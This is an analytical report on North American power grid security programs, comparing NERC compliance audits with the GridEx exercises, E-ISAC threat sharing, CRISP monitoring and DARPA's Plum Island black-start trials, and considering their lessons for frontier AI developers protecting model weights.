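# GridEx, the E-ISAC and CRISP compared with grid compliance audits, and their use for frontier AI developers

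## Grid security audits and the programs that run beside them

The North American power grid connects power plants, high-voltage lines and control centers across the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. More than a thousand companies and public bodies own or run parts of it. Since the late 2000s, those whose equipment matters to the wider network have had to meet cybersecurity standards, and auditors check their records every few years. Three other programs run beside the audits, with no fines for doing badly: GridEx, a security exercise; the E-ISAC, a center that collects and shares threat reports; and CRISP, which monitors traffic at the edge of utilities' networks.

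The question is whether these programs protect the grid better than the audits do, and whether they would work for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Utilities have long had to plan for attackers far stronger than themselves. Russian state hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and again a year later, and no single power company can match the resources of an intelligence service. AI developers face the same mismatch, but in their case an attacker could steal a trained model by copying its weights, the very large set of numbers it consists of.

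### Who secures the grid

Utilities handle most grid security themselves. They buy the firewalls, employ the security staff and decide, within limits, how much risk to accept. Those limits come from a regulatory system Congress set up in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes how that law divides authority. One certified organization develops reliability standards, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews and approves them. Either the organization, under FERC's oversight, or FERC itself may enforce the standards. FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that industry had founded decades earlier. FERC can order NERC to write a standard and can send back a bad draft, but teams drawn largely from the industry write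 the text, and industry members vote on it before it goes to NERC's board. The companies under audit therefore strongly influence what the auditors check.

NERC delegates most compliance checks to six regional bodies: the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC, Texas RE and WECC, which covers the West. They also have other duties. ReliabilityFirst's *2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026) lists monitoring and enforcing the standards, analyzing past events, training utilities and promoting "situational awareness", meaning a current picture of what is happening on the grid. The same regional body may therefore both train a utility and audit it.

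Outside the United States, NERC's reach depends on local law and agreements. In Nova Scotia, for example, the main utility complies with the NERC standards that the provincial regulator has approved, and the Northeast council monitors it. These terms are set by a 2010 memorandum, which NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) reproduces in part. In April 2026 NERC's board amended the agreement to include the province's new independent system operator.

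The US Department of Energy leads the federal government's security work with energy companies, but it does not write the standards or audit anyone against them. CRISP grew out of the department's network of national laboratories and its direct access to classified intelligence, neither of which NERC has.

AI companies already take part in this system as electricity customers. The minutes in NERC's agenda record the appointment of a Google employee to a seat for large electricity users on its technical committee on reliability and security, for 2026 to 2028.

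### A compliance audit in outline

The security standards, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, cover matters such as who may enter a control center, how staff log in from outside, what a company does after an intrusion and how it restores a damaged system. A utility first sorts its computer systems into high, medium and low impact, according to the harm that their loss or misuse could do to the bulk grid. The most demanding requirements apply to high- and medium-impact systems. The standards do not cover most of the local distribution network, the poles and wires that reach homes.

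Auditors work from a Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program Implementation Plan (CMEP IP), which changes every year. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP* introduces the current plan, which lists the risks that NERC and the regional bodies will prioritize in 2026. If remote access is on the list, for example, a utility with many remote connections can expect closer attention. The main grid operators face an audit at least once every three years; for others, the interval depends on the risk they pose.

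One of the CIP standards used in grid security audits requires a utility to check at least every 35 days whether software suppliers have issued security fixes for its high- and medium-impact systems. The utility then has another 35 days to install each fix that applies or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way.

1. The regional body gives notice, normally about three months ahead, and says which requirements it will examine and for what period. The period lies in the past and may reach back to the previous audit.
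2. The utility assembles evidence. Here that means the list of suppliers it follows, dated records of each check, installation logs, and any plans it wrote in place of a fix.
3. The audit team picks a sample of devices and dates, reads the records and interviews staff.
4. The team reports a finding. If fifty days passed between two checks, the utility has a possible violation, whether or not anyone exploited the gap.
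5. Enforcement staff at the regional body weigh how serious the lapse was and how long it lasted. The utility has to correct it. Minor cases often close without a fine; in serious ones the regional body proposes a penalty, NERC reviews it and files it with FERC.

The legal maximum is more than $1 million per violation per day, though actual penalties rarely come near the total this would allow. In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty, then the largest of its kind, against a company it did not name for 127 violations of the CIP standards. Utilities also report their own lapses between audits, so an audit is only one way a case can begin.

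An audit of this kind can show that a control existed, that staff operated it on the sampled days, and that the company kept records an outsider could follow. It also reaches companies that would never join a voluntary program. Much of its influence comes before the auditors arrive, because a manager who knows that someone will read the patch log has a reason to fund the patching. A fair comparison has to credit the audit with that effect, since a standard that nobody checked would probably change less.

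Compliance audits can miss an active intrusion. If an intruder logs in each week with an engineer's stolen password, the patch records may still be perfect, and auditors reviewing those records will find nothing wrong. They check samples of past compliance against a standard written before the latest attack methods were known, and they do not try to break in. A clean audit is evidence that the company did what the standard required, but only indirect evidence that an attacker would fail.

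Grid security standards do catch up with gaps in protection, but slowly. Many early CIP requirements guarded the boundary around critical systems and gave much less protection against an intruder already inside. In January 2023, FERC ordered a standard on monitoring traffic inside that boundary. It approved the first version, CIP-015-1, in June 2025 and told NERC to extend it to certain systems outside the boundary. The extended version was up for adoption at the NERC board's meeting on June 17, 2026, nearly three and a half years after the original order, along with a revised standard on physical security. Utilities get further years to comply.

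For urgent matters, NERC can issue an alert in weeks, whereas a standard takes years. In April 2026 its board approved an alert of the highest level, for publication in early May, on the sudden disconnection of data centers and other large computing loads. Grid companies that receive it must answer questions about how far they have carried out the actions it lists, but the alert does not create a new CIP requirement for auditors to enforce.

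### GridEx, the E-ISAC and CRISP

GridEx is an exercise held every two years since 2011 in which utilities and government agencies respond to a simulated cyber and physical attack on the grid. Most organizations take part for two days from their own premises, and chief executives and senior officials hold a separate one-day discussion.

The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) gathers reports of suspicious activity from utilities and governments and sends warnings to its members. NERC runs the center but keeps it separate from NERC's enforcement staff, so that a utility can report a problem without giving evidence to its auditors.

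CRISP, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, collects data from a passive sensor outside a participating utility's firewall and compares the data with government threat intelligence. The Department of Energy started the program, and utilities choose whether to join.

### Defensive effect

The rest of this report compares exercises, audits and sensors by a common measure, defensive effect, which is any change that makes an attack less likely to succeed, faster to detect or faster to recover from. Program managers like to count participants, bulletins and satisfied survey answers, but these are signs of activity and matter only if they lead to better prevention, detection or recovery.

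| Mechanism | Main aim | What would count as a defensive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Prevention, with some duties on detection and recovery | Intrusions fail more often at utilities that had to adopt a control |
| GridEx | Recovery | A utility restores service faster in a real event because of something it changed after an exercise |
| E-ISAC | Prevention and detection | A utility blocks or finds an attack because of a warning |
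| CRISP | Detection | Analysts find an intrusion that the utility had missed, or find it earlier |

The three parts overlap. The CIP standards require utilities to log security events and keep recovery plans, so auditors check some of each part. GridEx players sometimes find and fix a weakness, which is prevention. A CRISP finding at one company can lead to an E-ISAC warning that keeps the same attacker out of another.

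The mechanisms also depend on one another, which makes them harder to rank. When CRISP analysts tell a utility that one of its machines has been contacting a hostile address, the utility needs old logs to learn what the intruder did. Many utilities keep such logs because a CIP standard requires it. If the utility then removes the intruder, the sensor and the rule each deserve some of the credit. For recovery, the rule depends on the exercise. The standards require utilities to test their incident response plans at least once every 15 months, and a tabletop discussion can satisfy the requirement. An auditor can confirm that the discussion took place, but its quality depends on the exercise.

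Recovery does less to limit the harm from theft of model weights than from a power outage. A utility that loses power can restore it, and the sooner it does, the less harm the outage causes. A developer whose model weights have been stolen can fix the vulnerability and replace the passwords, but the thief still has the model. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from preventing the theft or detecting it early enough to interrupt the copying. Sabotage of a model or data center is closer to the utility's case.

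### Budgets and staff

NERC's 2026 budget is $128.3 million. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, reports that this is 4.3% more than in 2025 and that assessments, the charges on the industry that supply most of NERC's income, rose 4.9%. WECC announced that FERC accepted the budget on October 30, 2025, along with those of all six regional bodies.

Compliance monitoring and enforcement takes $25.8 million of the total, or about a fifth. About $10.0 million, or about 8%, is third-party funding for CRISP, which comes mostly from participating utilities and is separate from the general assessments. GridEx is part of the E-ISAC's work, and the E-ISAC is a department of NERC. The 2026 board minutes in NERC's agenda list the E-ISAC's chief executive, Michael Ball, among NERC's staff, along with two vice presidents, one for security operations and intelligence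 and one for member relations. The E-ISAC is therefore walled off from enforcement staff who work for the same corporation, under the same board.

NERC's compliance budget is two and a half times CRISP's, but it covers only NERC's own share of the audit work. The regional bodies, which carry out most of the audits, have separate budgets. MRO's *Draft 2027 Business Plan and Budget Available for Review and Comment* puts its spending at $28.3 million, up 1.9%. WECC plans to raise $38.5 million from assessments in 2027, up 8.0%. Both sums cover all the duties of the two bodies, including engineering studies and training, so neither shows the cost of auditing alone. None of these budgets includes what utilities spend on meeting the standards and keeping the evidence, which may well be the largest cost.

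A regional body can also use penalties it has collected to lower later assessments. When WECC wrote its draft, it had collected none to offset its 2027 assessments, though large penalties had been available in some earlier years. A lack of penalties may reflect good security, but it could equally reflect cases still open or lapses too small to fine.

NERC plans to increase assessments by 10.3% a year from 2027, reaching $153 million in 2029, up from $78 million in 2022. Calculated back from the 2029 figure, assessments are about $114 million for 2026 and $126 million for 2027. Part of the increase will refill NERC's reserves rather than fund new work.

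The American Public Power Association (APPA), the Large Public Power Council (LPPC) and the Transmission Access Policy Study Group (TAPS), which represent public power, responded to these plans. Their *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026) makes a modest request on the budget, that annual growth be kept slightly below 10%. Its other requests go further. It asks NERC to check whether its spending on threat intelligence and AI security duplicates federal agencies' work, and to state what improvement it expects from each major investment and how it will measure the result.

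APPA, LPPC and TAPS have an interest in lower charges, and they say they do not oppose spending that reliability and security justify. Their examples of good results are better identification of risks, better analysis, better data and less paperwork. These are only indirect signs of better defense, because a utility could achieve all four and still fail to detect an intruder who has an engineer's password.

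## How GridEx is designed and played

During GridEx, planners inside each utility send their colleagues reports of invented problems, and the colleagues respond as they would if the problems were real, using their own emergency plans, contact lists and chains of command. Nobody breaks into a network or switches off a power line. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, describes the eighth exercise, in November 2025, as a test of the grid's resilience against a coordinated attack by another country.

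For the first two days, called Distributed Play, organizations take part from their own premises. On the third day, executives discuss a separate scenario with U.S. and Canadian officials in the Executive Tabletop.

### Writing the event list

E-ISAC staff and specialists from the national laboratories start with a baseline scenario, which sets out who attacks the grid, how, and in what order. They then turn it into a master scenario events list, a timetable of everything players will learn. Each entry is called an inject and might be a fault alarm, a call from a sheriff or a television report. It normally gives the time, the recipient, the text of the message and the response the planners expect.

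The central list cannot be very specific, because hundreds of organizations with different equipment have to use it. NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx IV Lessons Learned* (2018) therefore treats customization as a separate step from writing the baseline scenario, and planners at the participating organizations do most of the customizing. If the central list has attackers destroying a transformer at an important substation, a utility's planner has to choose one of the utility's own substations, work out which lines would go out of service with it, estimate how many customers would lose power, and write the alarms that operators would see. A planner at a small distribution company with no such substation might turn the same event into a phone call from its supplier saying that power will be short by evening.

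Planners at neighboring companies also have to agree in advance on events that affect them both. If one utility's script has a shared line out of service while the other's has it carrying power, the operators will discover the contradiction in their first call and stop believing the exercise. The planners often settle these events with the reliability coordinator, which monitors the grid across a region and can give orders to the companies in it.

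Jesse Sythe's work at the utility Eversource illustrates the labor involved in GridEx. *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026), an interview by the security consultancy Gate 15, describes how he coordinated five exercises at Eversource's Connecticut control center, from GridEx II in 2013 to GridEx VI. He managed the injects and the event list, and built scenarios for the control-room simulator, which shows trainees the same screens as the real system. Afterwards he listed the things to fix. He joined the E-ISAC in 2022 and now manages the GridEx program.

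The planners know what is coming, so they do not play. On the day, they release the injects by email, by telephone or through a mock news site, watch how the players respond, and improvise when necessary. A player who calls the police reaches a colleague playing that role, unless the local force has joined the exercise. If the players solve a problem faster than expected, the planners can introduce the next one early.

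### GridEx VII, move by move

GridEx VII took place on November 14 and 15, 2023, with the tabletop on November 16. Its Distributed Play had five stages, called moves and numbered from 0 to 4. The 2021 exercise also had five. ASIS International's *North American Companies Dive into Continent’s Largest Grid Security Exercise* says that Move 0 in 2021 covered the week before play, when reports of cyber and physical threats to electricity infrastructure began to appear across North America. The other four moves fill the two days of play, two on each day.

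The incidents below are invented because only participants see the full event list. The utility, a medium-sized company with its own control center, is also invented. The incidents are of kinds that GridEx planners have used. Security Magazine lists malware aimed at industrial control systems, ransomware, compromised suppliers, rifle fire at high-voltage substations and explosions at gas pipelines among the scenario elements of GridEx's first decade.

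In Move 0 the utility's staff receive warnings, but nothing has been damaged yet. The E-ISAC circulates a simulated bulletin about a foreign intelligence service probing power companies, and a supplier of substation software admits that an intruder has been inside its network. The security team has to decide how seriously to take these warnings, whether to tell the control room, and whether to cancel anyone's leave. A company that does nothing will start the first morning with fewer people on hand.

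Move 1 opens with someone shooting at a substation. Oil drains out of a transformer, and the transformer shuts down. Most utilities have rehearsed this kind of physical incident. The players call the police, keep repair crews away until officers have secured the site, and reroute power. Some will wonder about the previous week's bulletin, although nothing so far connects it with the shooting.

The connection appears in Move 2, when three people in different rooms start to get in one another's way.

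The control-room operator is at a simulator because another shift is running the real grid next door. With the transformer gone, a nearby line is carrying 96% of its safe limit. Then a breaker at a second substation opens without a command from the operator. If one more line fails, the remaining ones could overload and disconnect in turn, which is how large blackouts spread. When flow exceeds one of the limits that are most dangerous to break, operators have at most 30 minutes to reduce it. The operator asks one power plant to produce less and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, to produce more. The operator also calls the reliability coordinator and tries to close the breaker remotely.

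Meanwhile, a security analyst has a new E-ISAC bulletin with the file signature of a poisoned software update from the supplier in Move 0. The analyst searches the company's computers for it. The real machines are clean, so the planner hands the analyst a sheet of paper reporting matches on two engineering workstations that can send settings to substations. The standard response is to cut the connection between those workstations and the substations at once. But the operator's commands travel over part of the same connection, so cutting it would stop the operator from opening or closing breakers from the control room. Crews would have to drive out and do it by hand, including at the substation where there was gunfire that morning.

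The company's lawyer is involved because of the reporting deadlines. Once a utility determines that an intruder has compromised or disrupted one of its critical control systems, the CIP standards give it one hour to notify the E-ISAC and, in the United States, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Department of Energy has its own reporting form, with separate deadlines. The lawyer wants to know whether the analyst has *determined* that there was an intrusion or only suspects one, and who in the company has the authority to say so. The lawyer also asks the analyst to copy the two workstations before wiping them, since prosecutors and insurers may want the evidence. The analyst would rather move on to the next machine, because copying takes time.

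The exercise has no single correct answer here. The shift manager may keep the connection for another twenty minutes, until the power flows are safe, and then cut it. Another company might cut it immediately and send out crews. The exercise can show the three people that their separate plans conflict, and show a manager that nobody has written down who decides.

By Move 3, the trouble has spread beyond the company. An explosion on a gas pipeline has left two power plants short of fuel, ransomware has locked the billing system, and a rumor on the mock news site blames the outages on the utility's own staff. The analysts have worked for a day and a half. The company can ask for help through Cyber Mutual Assistance, a program in which utilities lend each other security specialists. According to Security Magazine, players activated the program during GridEx V in 2019. An executive then has to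 choose between sending the company's specialists to a neighboring utility in worse condition and keeping them in case the attackers return.

Move 4 covers recovery. The operators decide which customers get power back first, and may have to restore a water treatment plant before a much larger number of homes. Engineers must verify that a workstation is clean before they reconnect it to a substation. A replacement for a large transformer can take more than a year to build, so the plan must also cover running the network without it. Afterwards the planners collect the players' notes while memories are fresh and send their observations to the E-ISAC.

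### The executives' day

The Executive Tabletop of GridEx VII had four acts and opened with control centers losing the data links between them. In this kind of tabletop, a facilitator describes the situation, participants say what their organizations would do, and the situation then develops in the next act, usually getting worse.

Grid operators depend on the data links between control centers. Each center measures voltages and power flows on its own equipment every few seconds and receives similar measurements from its neighbors over dedicated links. Software combines the two into a picture of the regional network, then calculates what would happen if any one line or power plant failed. If the links go down, power keeps flowing and operators can still see their own lines, but their data on neighboring networks is out of date, and the software can no longer reliably predict the effects of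 the next failure.

On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working, and the utility's operators had not noticed. The regional coordinator's network model was also out of action for much of the time, partly because it lacked correct data on a line elsewhere. Lines failed one after another for more than an hour while the people responsible had no clear view of the danger.

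Without data links, operators can read measurements to each other by telephone. They can also send less power across shared lines, to leave a margin for what they cannot see, and post staff at important substations to read the meters. All of this is feasible for an afternoon, but keeping it up for days takes far more people than most companies have. The telephones also depend on communications companies whose equipment needs electricity from the same grid.

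At that point the problem reaches chief executives. They can agree on how to share scarce staff and spare equipment, decide what to say in public, ask communications companies to repair the utilities' circuits first, and tell governments what help they need. Federal help may include orders. Under a 2015 law, the US president can declare a grid security emergency, after which the secretary of energy can order grid companies to take specific measures. GridEx V in 2019 was the first to try out such an order, as CyberScoop reported before the event. In a real emergency, an official in Washington would probably know less about a regional network than its operators do, so the executives would need to say quickly which orders would help and which would make things worse. They would also need a way to confirm that an order arriving over damaged communications was genuine.

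The two parts of GridEx therefore put different people under pressure. An operator in Distributed Play has minutes to act and fairly clear authority over a piece of equipment. The executives have more time, but they must make commitments that depend on other companies and two national governments, none of which has authority over all the others.

### GridEx VIII

The next exercise ran on November 18 and 19, 2025, and the executives met on November 20. Its planners set the story in a fictional country that was hosting a sporting event during a heat wave. Using an invented country meant that no one had to assign roles to real governments, and that companies in Texas and Ontario could share one background story. The heat wave left the players with little spare capacity from the start, because air conditioning raises demand while power lines can safely carry less as hot wires stretch and sag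 towards the trees. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) also lists military threats and drones among the scenario elements.

In one part of the scenario, several drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard at a nuclear power station, as Utility Dive reported from NERC's account of the exercise. A switchyard is the outdoor equipment that connects a power station to the grid. Damage to it can force the plant to stop delivering power when the grid has none to spare. It can also cut off the outside supply that normally runs the plant's cooling systems, so the plant has to rely on its emergency generators. The damage does not breach the reactor itself.

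The drones also raised legal questions for the lawyers. US aviation law treats a drone like any other aircraft, and the federal regulator rarely allows a private company to bring one down. Kimberly Mielcarek, a NERC vice president, told Utility Dive that utilities can monitor drone traffic near their sites but can deal with a drone only once it is on the ground, "which is often too late." A security manager who got this inject could record the flight path, move staff indoors and call the police, but the player standing in for the police might not have had clear authority to bring the drone down either. Congress widened the powers of state and local police over drones in a defense law signed that December, a month after the exercise.

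GridEx VIII also made it realistic for smaller companies to take part. Unlike a large utility, a rural cooperative with two or three people in its IT department cannot spare an employee like Sythe to spend months on injects and simulator cases. In *GridEx VIII*, Graham (2025), the chief security and compliance officer of Basin Electric, a power cooperative in North Dakota, describes two smaller formats that the E-ISAC introduced for such companies.

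GridEx-in-a-Box is a reduced version of the full exercise. It has two short scenarios, one on physical security and one on cybersecurity, each with an abbreviated event list. The planner picks the ready-made injects that fit the company's equipment. The other format is a slide-based tabletop with notes for the discussion leader. A company can use it to talk through who would do what without staging anything in real time. Graham points out that utilities that missed the November dates can still use the materials, including in years without a GridEx, and can count the session as one of the plan tests that the CIP standards require.

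The main thing the small formats lose is contact with other organizations. A company that works through slides in its own meeting room can discover that its contact list is out of date, but it is less likely to learn that its neighbor plans to use the same spare transformer. Still, many small utilities would otherwise have had no exercise at all, and attackers target them too. Kovacs (2025), in *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise*, notes that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, breached a small public utility in Massachusetts and stayed for 300 days.

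### Who takes part

Participation grew for most of the first decade, fell by half in the next four years, and then partly recovered.

| Exercise | Organizations | People |
|---|---|---|
| GridEx I (2011) | – | 180 |
| GridEx II (2013) | 234 | – |
| GridEx III (2015) | 364 | more than 4,400 |
| GridEx IV (2017) | 450 | more than 6,500 |
| GridEx V (2019) | 526 | more than 7,000 |
| GridEx VI (2021) | 293 | – |
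| GridEx VII (2023) | 252 | 15,487 (estimate) |
| GridEx VIII (2025) | more than 370 | about 28,000 (reported) |

The figures for 2011 and 2017 come from Daily Energy Insider's *Utilities to practice crisis response, address gaps in cybersecurity planning during GridEx*, and those for 2019 come from Security Magazine. The 2019 total included more than 40 state governments. The National Governors Association helped four of them, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho and Maryland, use the exercise for their own energy security planning.

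The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the 44% fall between 2019 and 2021. Utilities were keeping their control-room staff apart, and the executives met by video for the first time. The pandemic explains the further drop in 2023 less well. RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* noted that the number of organizations was the lowest since 2013, even though the number of individual players had grown. So the organizations that remained fielded larger teams, while others, quite possibly the smaller ones, stayed away.

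The recovery in 2025 fits that reading. Michael Ball of the E-ISAC told Kovacs that participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70%, and that Canadian participation also rose. Earlier exercise reports had recommended both changes. Natural gas, water and telecommunications companies also took part. *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill*, from the rural electric cooperatives' association NRECA, reports that 77 cooperatives participated, up from 35 in 2023. The 42 additional cooperatives account for roughly a third of the whole increase. NRECA credits the new formats, but its threat analysis center had also worked with the E-ISAC to make joining easier, and the two effects are hard to separate.

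The 2025 total is still well below the 2019 total, and the two are not quite comparable. Both count organizations, so a cooperative that talks through a set of slides counts the same as a utility that plays for two days with a simulator and hundreds of staff.

The counts of people are even less reliable. Only some of the 252 organizations in GridEx VII told NERC how many of their staff had played. The average was 61, and NERC multiplied it by 252 to get 15,487. (The unrounded average must have been nearer 61.5, since 61 times 252 is 15,372.) This method assumes that the organizations that did not answer had teams as large, on average, as those that did. If, say, 100 organizations answered with an average of 61, and the other 152 had 20 players each, the true total would have been about 9,100.

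The way of counting participants also seems to have changed since the earlier exercises. The figures for 2017 and 2019 work out to 13 or 14 people per organization. The typical team is unlikely to have more than quadrupled in size by 2023, so the earlier figures probably covered mainly people who had registered by name. The reported figure of 28,000 for 2025 works out to about 76 per organization, a quarter more than in 2023, although many of the newcomers were small utilities that would be expected to lower the average. Large companies may have involved many more of their staff, but an estimate that relies heavily on the companies that responded could produce the same increase. The number of organizations is a more reliable measure of GridEx's reach.

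NERC released its report on GridEx VIII on March 2, 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, the report includes improvements NERC plans for GridEx IX in 2027. Registration for GridEx IX was open by October 19, 2026, which gives planners more than a year to prepare if the E-ISAC holds it in November as usual.

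## What GridEx and live-attack exercises have shown

A company can take part in GridEx and defend itself no better afterwards, so attendance figures show only how far the exercise reaches. The E-ISAC could not watch the players in 2023 because they were working inside 252 organizations at once. It relied instead on a survey after the exercise, which 82 of the organizations answered.

### How the E-ISAC evaluates GridEx

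A 33% response rate is reasonable for a voluntary survey, but the respondents were self-selected. A company that fielded a large team and held a proper review would have had more to report, and been more willing to report it, than one whose staff returned to their normal work partway through the first day. The results therefore probably look better than they would have if everyone had answered, although companies with complaints about the exercise also had a reason to reply.

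The possible error is large. Suppose that 74 of the 82 respondents, or 90%, had said that GridEx improved their response plans. The true share could still be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 170 organizations that did not respond would have agreed, to 97%, if all of them would have, and the survey itself could not narrow that range.

Even a full response would have left a second problem. The person who fills in the form is likely to be the company's lead planner, who has spent months writing injects and would like to believe they helped. The planner can also give only an opinion on whether the company is better prepared, because no real attack has tested it.

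The survey is more useful for collecting problems. If one utility reports that its satellite phones did not work indoors, others can check theirs, even if few companies replied.

NERC's report on GridEx V, held in 2019, graded the exercise against its own objectives and marked the result "Achieved". The objectives included engaging senior leaders and gathering lessons learned, which organizers can meet by persuading chief executives to attend and writing a report afterwards. The grade is therefore decent evidence that the E-ISAC ran the exercise it had planned, but little evidence that the exercise improved defenses. NERC had also set the objectives and run the event it was grading.

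RTO Insider reported that NERC and federal representatives credited GridEx VI with helping the industry prepare for the threats it then faced. Security Magazine credits the exercises and the work that followed them with stronger procedures for crisis communications. Both claims may well be true, but they concern preparation rather than performance in a real outage or intrusion.

The best example of a lasting change is probably Cyber Mutual Assistance, a program through which utilities lend each other security specialists. Utilities had shared line crews after storms for decades but had no similar arrangement for cyberattacks. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group of utility chief executives that works with the federal government, set one up after GridEx III in 2015, partly in response to that exercise. The program's legal agreement lets members send specialists without first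 negotiating who pays and who is liable. The program may be less useful against a capable attacker, since an attack on many companies at once would leave few specialists to spare.

### Two recommendations and what came of them

NERC raised the need for backup communications after GridEx VI in 2021 and again after GridEx VII, whose executive tabletop opened with the loss of data links between control centers. Daily Energy Insider reported that the tabletop's recommendations included looking at ways to keep voice and data communications working. The executives met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations, and the E-ISAC began to draw up an action plan. Manny Cancel, then the E-ISAC's chief executive, told reporters that several companies had already started to carry out some of the recommendations.

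Communications came up again in NERC's summary of the GridEx VIII findings (reposted in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*), which recommends that reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council improve their communication processes so that they can keep coordinating in a large emergency.

Three exercises in a row thus led to a recommendation on communications. Perhaps nobody fixed the problem, or perhaps companies bought equipment after 2021 and the planners then wrote a harder scenario that exposed the next weakness. The wording gives some support to the second explanation, because the latest recommendation concerns procedures between two named groups, while the earlier one concerned keeping the links themselves working. But Cancel's remark shows only that some companies had started, not how many control centers could now reach their neighbors with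 the public telephone network down.

The rules already require the main grid operators to have a second means of voice communication that uses a different medium from the first, and to test it every month. This protects them well if one system breaks, but the second system may still fail during a long blackout, when batteries run down at radio sites and telephone exchanges and fuel trucks cannot reach the generators. A monthly test on a day with normal power would not reveal this problem.

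The clearest dated change came from regulation. In January 2020 FERC told NERC to write requirements for keeping the data links between control centers available, not just protecting the data from tampering and eavesdropping. FERC approved the revised standard, CIP-012-2, in May 2024, and it took effect in July 2026. Utilities now need a plan for handling the loss of those links and restoring them, and auditors can ask to see it. Little of this change can be credited to GridEx, because FERC gave the order almost two years before GridEx VI. The standard does not cover spoken communication, which operators fall back on when the data links fail.

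The GridEx VIII recommendation on drones has a shorter history. Participants cannot legally stop a drone in flight, and Utility Dive reports that there was confusion even over detecting one, because government agencies had given participants differing guidance on which technologies they could legally use. Some of the difficulty comes from how detectors work. Radar bounces its own signal off the drone, but other devices pick up the radio traffic between the drone and its pilot, which can raise questions under federal wiretapping law depending on what they record.

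NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to work with industry to identify technology that utilities can legally use against drones, and to clarify what help is available during an attack. Congress had already changed part of the law in the December 2025 defense act, which widened police powers over drones. The president signed the act more than two months before NERC published its report, so the report cannot have prompted the change. Lawmakers had been arguing over such powers for years.

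The act helps a utility if its local police have the equipment and training and can arrive in time, but a drone may need only a couple of minutes to cross from a public road to a transformer. The utility's own guards are in about the same legal position as before, and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, is still pressing for companies to have the right to stop drones that enter their airspace. Federal law enforcement had already warned state and local officials in 2021 about a crashed drone that someone appeared to have modified to attack energy infrastructure. GridEx VIII presented the legal problem to many companies and officials at the same time, which may help the lobbying even if it did not start it.

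Recommendations that the E-ISAC can carry out by itself have fared better. Earlier reports had urged it to bring in more small utilities, and by the next exercise it had produced the ready-made kits that Graham describes. Progress on radios or drone law depends on companies and governments that the E-ISAC cannot command.

### Attacks on real equipment at Plum Island

A GridEx player who searches for malware receives the result on a sheet of paper. In exercises on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island, players have had to find the malware themselves while the attackers were still in the network. These live-attack exercises began as a test of new tools for restoring a grid after a cyberattack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was funding the tools under a program called Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems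 (RADICS). The program aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider.

The players had to carry out a black start, which means restarting a grid that has no power anywhere. Most large power plants need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Operators therefore begin with a generator that can start without outside power, such as a diesel generator, and use it to energize a line to a larger plant. That plant helps start the next one. Engineers call the route a crank path. At each step, the operators have to reconnect only as many customers as the available power can supply. If they connect too many at once, the generator slows, its protective equipment disconnects it, and the operators have to start again.

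DARPA built a test grid of miniature substations, joined by power lines and designed to work like real ones, with safeguards for the equipment and the people running it. DARPA's account of the design, reposted in Law in Action's *The Nightmare of Keeping the Lights On*, describes a crank path that ran through several utilities, so that one had to recover before it could help the next. Each trial aimed to get power to a "critical asset" on the island (DARPA, 2021). The Department of Energy recruited volunteers from the power industry, who worked beside the researchers who had built the tools. A red team of specialists playing the attackers tried to stop them.

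The fourth trial, the largest up to then, ran from November 1 to 7, 2018. According to Defense One (2018), more than 100 people took part, and in the scenario the whole country had been without power for weeks. The grid operators had to start two separate utilities from diesel generators. CyberScoop compares the red team's methods with the 2015 attack in Ukraine, in which hackers also flooded a power company's telephone lines so that customers could not report outages.

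An intruder who controls a utility's software can make a dead line look live on the operator's screen. According to DARPA's account, a whole area could then stay dark because nobody would know it needed power. Some of the tools therefore checked for electricity without using the utility's systems. E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* describes sensors on a balloon that searched for Wi-Fi hotspots and electromagnetic signals. A building with a working Wi-Fi router probably has power.

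The balloons were unreliable in bad weather. The researchers tried a kite, but the wind was too strong for that too, according to a *Wired* report quoted by Sophos. The red team kept attacking in the meantime. A tabletop exercise would probably not have produced this small finding, because participants can say they would send up a balloon and move on without testing whether it works.

The trials also had a result that nobody needed to grade, because the critical asset either had power or did not. This is a much better measure than "Achieved", but it is limited evidence about ordinary utilities, since the volunteers had experimental tools and the inventors beside them. Any success could have been due to the operators, the tools or the inventors' help. To separate these, DARPA would have needed several similar teams facing the same attack, some with the tools and some without. Each trial took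 about a hundred people and a week on an island, so that would have been very expensive.

Bloomberg Law's *Darpa Drills Show Potential Devastation of Hack on Power Grid* (2022) reports five such drills over three years. The Department of Energy then turned the idea into training for utilities called Liberty Eclipse, a name it had already given to its part in the 2018 trial. The department's Idaho National Laboratory dates the first full-scale exercise to 2022. Daniel Hearn, a security researcher at the laboratory, led a red team that began work months in advance.

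Each utility brings the people who defend its computers and the people who run its power system, and the two groups have to work together. *Does practice make perfect?*, a 2024 presentation from the laboratory, explains that the exercise needs an island because few grid operators would let anyone attack the systems that supply their customers. It also reports that the exercises exposed gaps in how teams carried out even good plans under pressure. This matters for reading GridEx results, because a plan that works in discussion may fail when an analyst has to find the right log on an unfamiliar machine during an outage.

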